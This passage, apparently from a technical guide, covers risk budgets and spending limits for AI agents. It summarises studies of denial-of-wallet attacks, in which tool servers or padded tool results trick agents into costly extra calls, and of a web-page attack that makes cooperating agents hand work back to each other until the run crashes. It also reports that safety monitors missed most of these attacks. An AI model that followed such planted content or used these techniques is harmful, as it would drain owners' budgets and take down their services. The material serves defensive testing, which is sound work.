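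Measuring small risks directly takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes a catastrophe less than 1% of the time, an owner needs about 300 independent trials without one. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. The trials also have to resemble the requests that parents choose to send. Few owners will have that many deployments.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a risk budget helps when the estimates are good but imperfect. The simulated runtime estimated each action's chance of failure and the harm it would do, then chose whether to run the action directly, check it, try it in a sandbox or ask a person. Adding a budget for total risk raised the share of runs with a seriously harmful action from 7.02% to 11.82%, with the same amount of compute used for checks.

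Once the budget filled up during a run, the runtime sent even low-risk actions for checks and had less compute for the dangerous ones. The comparison slightly disadvantages the version with the budget, because that version also consulted people on half as many actions. At an equal number of approvals, the two versions did about equally well, so the budget still did not reduce harm.

The simulation also shows why Wang's first condition is hard to meet. An estimate that is right on average is too low about half the time, but Wang's proof requires one that is never too low. In the version with a budget, the true expected harm was above the estimate for 54% of the actions that ran directly. Many of these errors cancelled out, so the harm from those actions was only 2% over the budget. But about half of all the harm came from actions that had gone through a check first, and the budget didn't include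 that harm.

Risk estimates are more useful for deciding which actions to check first than for enforcing a risk budget. If every estimate is half what it should be, the most dangerous actions still rank highest, but a 5% budget allows up to 10% risk. In the same simulation, a simple rule that gave the strongest checks to the actions with the highest estimated risk had a harmful action in 5.82% of runs, though it consulted people more often. For the few actions that could ruin the shop, the owner can set fixed limits instead of using estimates, such as one deployment per job and no deletions of live data.

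## Attacks that exhaust budgets, and tests of the limits

An outsider can cost an agent's owner a lot of money by making the agent do unnecessary work, even if the agent can't touch live data. Security researchers call this denial of wallet. The term comes from cloud services that charge by use, where an attacker can run up a customer's bill by sending requests. With agents, an attacker can do this by controlling something the agent reads, such as the results of an outside tool, without sending requests or stealing a key.

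An attack may run up a bill like the accounting agent's, but unlike an accidental loop, an attacker can plan around a limit.

### A detour on the way to a correct answer

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built tool servers that waste an agent's tokens. Each server offers the same functions as a legitimate one, but it leads the agent through several extra calls and gets it to write a long input for each. The server then returns the correct result, so the user has no reason to complain.

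They tested six models on 464 questions from two public collections, ToolBench and BFCL. These three cases include the largest and smallest increases:

| Model and collection | Output tokens per question, normally | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times |

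The ratio of 658 is so high mainly because Mistral Large normally needs very few tokens. Seed-32B wrote more tokens than Mistral Large under attack, although its ratio was a tenth as large. The total is more useful to an owner than the ratio, and averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per question for every model. Depending on the model and collection, 76% to 96% of attacked runs both followed the detour and completed the task.

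The limit of 16,384 tokens per answer did little to help because it applied to each call separately, so six calls could use 98,304 tokens.

Monitoring didn't help much either. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch their own behaviour and had two safety models read the whole run, but these checks flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. Safety models look for harmful content, and these runs contained nothing unusual except their length. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but the attack usually still worked within them and used as much of the allowance as it could.

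The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines, which matters to anyone who runs a model on their own hardware. The tests used a simulator and questions that needed only one tool, so the figures may differ for agents in commercial use.

### Paying for the same text repeatedly

The attack in Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, mostly inflates what the model reads. Because each call resends the conversation, the owner pays again for every earlier tool result. If an attacker adds T tokens to each result and the agent makes N model calls, the extra input is

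T × N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

If an attack adds 5,000 tokens to each result and the agent calls the model ten times, nine padded results reach it. They contain 45,000 tokens of padding, but the owner pays for 225,000 because each call resends the earlier results.

Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in a small test with GPT-5.5, in which they added 400 tokens to the results of a document search. When they padded only the first result, each later call had about 400 extra input tokens. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. The agent found the right document in all eight sessions, so the user would have noticed nothing. The excess disappeared when the runtime removed the padding before the next call.

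The main experiment had 243 runs across six model families. In the worst run, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Normal conversations also grow. Without an attack, the median total ranged from 1 to 55 times the first call, depending on the model, so the worst run didn't necessarily cost 14,293 times as much as a normal one.

The 69 attacked sessions with a listed price cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most. Nine normal sessions cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most, though they involved a different task. In a separate test that limited the workflow to four steps, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, because the padding had little time to build up.

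An attacker therefore gains more from keeping a session going than from one huge result. Llama 3.3 70B stopped within two turns in all nine runs of the most direct attack. Attacks that began with small results or grew gradually kept it working longer and used more input.

### Removing the padding without stopping the work

The runtime could delete old tool results, but an agent often needs them. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results. When the runtime deleted those results, agents completed only 2 of the tasks with each of two providers. They completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other when the runtime instead replaced each old result with a short list of facts, extracted by ordinary code.

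They combined this with four checks before each new model call: the size of the input, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and total spending. The checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay, and the growth check acted first in 40 of them. A recorded attack can't adapt, so they also wrote sequences that stayed just under the growth limit. The other checks caught those, but spending reached as much as 10.5 cents, slightly over the 10-cent cap.

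Strict limits also stopped honest work. A cap of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate jobs in one test, each of which needed 8 to 12 steps. In another, 24 legitimate jobs ran once under a fixed spending cap and once under a cap that rose when ordinary code confirmed progress:

| | Fixed cap of $0.10 | Cap rising to $0.13, then $0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished | 13 | 22 |
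| Jobs the cap stopped | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per job started | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Cost per job finished | $0.183 | $0.123 |

All nine stopped jobs had completed nine of their ten steps. The lower cap reduced the cost of each attempt but raised the cost of each finished job by about 50%. The comparison doesn't show that checking progress helped, because a flat cap of $0.16 might have done just as well.

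Owners can't count on tool servers to provide such limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public projects for Model Context Protocol servers and connections. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, and one of the 17 limited cost. The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of the protocol's Python toolkit, who replied that the application has to limit what it feeds back to the model.

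### Agents that hand work back to each other

An attacker can also stop a group of agents by making them wait for one another. Malla and Siby tested this in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) on a team of specialised web agents that could ask one another for help. The attacker controlled only web pages. One page led a shopping agent to involve a research agent, and a second page led the research agent to hand a task back to the shopping agent, which was still waiting for its answer. CrewAI, the toolkit running the agents, couldn't resolve this circular wait, and the run crashed.

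Malla and Siby ran the attack 12 times for each model under each of three conditions:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Extra safety instructions | Planning step before acting | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% | 100% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The safety instructions made a clear difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.2, the drop from 83% to 67% is a difference of two runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user about the trick in 92% of its runs. Newer models may also resist it, but an owner who switches models can't assume the new one will.

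The attack took down the owner's service, but Malla and Siby didn't measure its financial cost. If a toolkit kept answering the requests instead of crashing, the same loop could continue until the budget ran out.

Malla and Siby want controls that don't depend on the model detecting the trick. For example, the runtime could keep a list of agents waiting for an answer and refuse any request that hands work back to one of them. A depth limit of one layer would also have blocked the second handover.

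### What limits per call, run and owner can stop

A limit on each call doesn't stop the two spending attacks, because they spread their cost over several calls. A limit on each run cuts off the chain of calls, but an attacker who affects many runs can use up the full allowance in each. A limit on the owner's total spending covers all runs, but when spending reaches it, legitimate work stops too.

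Suppose the shop has a support chatbot with 1,000 sessions a day, and an attacker controls a tool that 250 of them use. At Zhang and colleagues' average prices, a normal day costs $14. With the attacked sessions spread evenly over the day, the limits would have these effects:

| Limits | Bill for the day | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $215.50 | Perhaps none, if the agent still answers correctly |
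| $0.10 per session | At most $35.50 | Up to 250 sessions stop early |
| $20 per day | $20 | The chatbot stops after about 93 sessions |
| $0.10 per session and $20 per day | At most $20 | The chatbot may stop after about 563 sessions |
| $0.10 per session and $50 per day | At most $35.50 | Up to 250 sessions stop early, and the rest continue |

The $20 limit leaves more than 40% to spare on a normal day. If sessions arrive at a steady rate from midnight, the attack still shuts down the chatbot by about 2:15 a.m. A hard cap prevents a large bill by stopping the service, which may be what the attacker wants.

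The last row works better because the session limit keeps the attack from using up the daily limit. The owner could protect more customers by giving the tool its own daily limit. The runtime would then disconnect only that tool, and the other 750 sessions would be unaffected.

### Preparing a test

An owner can test these limits without a real attacker or a large bill. They replace the model with a script that makes the requests the test needs, much as Muruaga inserted attack calls into test runs. A stand-in for the outside service records every request it receives and can delay, repeat or drop its replies.

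Each log entry should name the owner, session, agent and parent, and give the request's number, the amount, the decision and the balance before and after. The tester can then check the whole budget with an equation from Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*:

free + in transfer + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = granted

"Uncertain" is money for operations that the runtime may have sent but whose outcome is unknown. "Written off" is money that the owner has given up on settling. If the owner granted $10, the balances might be $4 free, $1 in transfer, $2 reserved, $1 uncertain and $2 spent. After every entry, the balances must add up to the grant, and none may be negative.

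Zhu and Wang also require every outside action to match exactly one operation in the budget records, because the total could be correct even if the runtime had missed a payment. Testers check this by comparing the runtime's log with the stand-in service's record.

| Test | Log entry that shows a pass | Log entry that shows a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents request the last dollar at once | One "reserved $1" and 31 "refused, $0 free" | A second "reserved $1" |
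| An agent requests a negative, infinite or missing amount | "Refused, invalid amount", with the balance unchanged | "Granted", or a changed balance |
| The runtime crashes after sending a $1 payment | "Outcome unknown, $1 held" | "Timed out, $1 returned" |
| The owner cancels a parent with live children | "All children stopped", then "unused tokens returned" | "Unused tokens returned" while a child is still running |
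| A child requests write access from a parent that can only read | "Refused, parent lacks write access" | "Write access granted" |
| An agent 100,000 tokens below its ceiling makes 101 requests for 1,000 | "Escalated, ceiling reached" for the last request | "Granted" for the last request |
| An agent opens a new session after using the owner's daily limit | "Refused, $0 left today" | "$0 spent today" |

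### The last dollar

The 32 requests have to arrive together, or the test won't reveal a missing lock. The tester should repeat the test many times, since the fault may appear only with unlucky timing. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, reports a test of this kind with 32 or 128 programs competing for each of 82 allowances. Of the 6,560 attempts, 82 succeeded, one for each allowance, and the log recorded the other 6,478 as refusals.

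That test checked only the record of allowances and carried out no operations. The shop's tester should also confirm that the stand-in service received one request. If the runtime queues requests instead of refusing them, 31 "queued" entries also count as a pass. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) sets the same standard for two permitted requests that need the same resource. At most one may reserve it, and the runtime must recheck the other against the new balance.

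The result should be different if the agents run on two machines that have lost contact. Zhu and Wang prove that the machines can't both remain free to spend a shared dollar, because each one's records would show a dollar left, both would approve a request, and together they would spend two. The runtime has to assign the dollar to one machine before they lose contact, and the other should log "refused, no local budget".

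### Invalid and missing amounts

The tester should try invalid amounts in top-up requests, sub-agent allowances and the provider's usage reports. Concordat's early version would have failed the check on sub-agent allowances, because a negative allowance raised the parent's balance.

A runtime needs to treat a missing amount differently when the provider failed to report it, because the call may already have cost money. Khan cites four reports of missing usage data from Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents. If the runtime reserved $1 and gets no usage figure, a safe entry is "usage missing, charged $1". An entry of "settled at $0" shows a fault, even though the equation still balances.

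### A crash, and a payment that arrives late

The tester should stop the runtime at several stages of the payment, because the right answer depends on which stage the payment had reached. Zhu and Wang's runtime, like Agent libOS, reserves the money and records permission to send the request before sending it.

| Point of the crash | Expected entry after the restart |
|---|---|
| Before the reservation | No reservation |
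| After the reservation, before permission to send | "Never sent, $1 released" |
| After permission to send, before sending | "Outcome unknown, $1 held" |
| After sending, before settlement | "Outcome unknown, $1 held", then the result once the service confirms it |

The third row is cautious, since nothing has left the machine, but the runtime can't tell that from its own records.

Zhu and Wang use a budget for two payments to explain why a timeout doesn't prove that a payment failed. Agents A and B each receive enough for one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the runtime assumes that the payment failed and gives the money to B. B pays again, and then A's original payment goes through. The service has now made three payments, although every division of the budget looked correct at the time.

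To test for this, the stand-in service holds back A's reply until after the timeout. B's second request should be refused. If the service then confirms A's payment twice, the log should contain one settlement and one "duplicate, no change". *KedgeFlow* passed a related check by rejecting confirmations with the wrong identifying details and leaving the outcome unknown until a matching confirmation arrived.

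A reply that the service hasn't received the payment isn't enough to release the money either, because the request may still be on its way. Zhu and Wang require the service to confirm that it hasn't accepted the request and will refuse it if it arrives later. Without that confirmation, the money has to stay on hold or be written off.

### Cancelled parents and children's permissions

The cancellation test should cancel the parent while one child has a call in progress and another is waiting to start. After that, the log should contain no new calls except the runtime's own clean-up. The call in progress keeps its reservation until it settles. When the waiting child wakes, its first request should produce "refused, parent cancelled".

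The tester should also cancel while a token allowance is in transit to a child agent on another machine. During the transfer, the tokens belong to neither agent. The test passes if the transfer ends as either "child accepted" or "transfer cancelled", never both, and if a repeated message adds no tokens.

A runtime can also count the same budget twice when two parents share a specialist. If both parents pass it a reference to the same 10,000 tokens, its balance should be 10,000, and a balance of 20,000 indicates a fault.

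In the permission test, a runtime that trims requests may log "read access granted" instead of a refusal. The tester should then make the child try to write, because a correct entry at the start doesn't prevent writes if the tool doesn't check it. The last-dollar test is also worth repeating with two children that both have permission to pay, since narrowing permissions doesn't limit total spending.

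### Small requests and new sessions

The 101 small requests test whether the runtime adds them up. Each needs its own number, so that the runtime doesn't treat them as repeats of one request, and each entry should include the running total. The tester should then split the requests among several sub-agents. The total should be the same, and the 101st request should still go to the owner.

The new-session test should also cover a new agent name, a second API key and a restart of the runtime. If the shop's daily limit is $20 and the first session spent all of it, every later entry that day should list the same owner and $20 already spent. The test should be repeated after any temporary counters expire, since LiteLLM's session counters last only an hour by default.

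A test that never fails may be unable to detect the fault. Zhu and Wang deliberately added a faulty refund after a timeout to their program and confirmed that their tests caught it. The shop's tester can do the same by removing the lock on the budget, allowing negative amounts or restarting the daily count with each session. If the matching test still passes, the tester has to fix it before relying on it.
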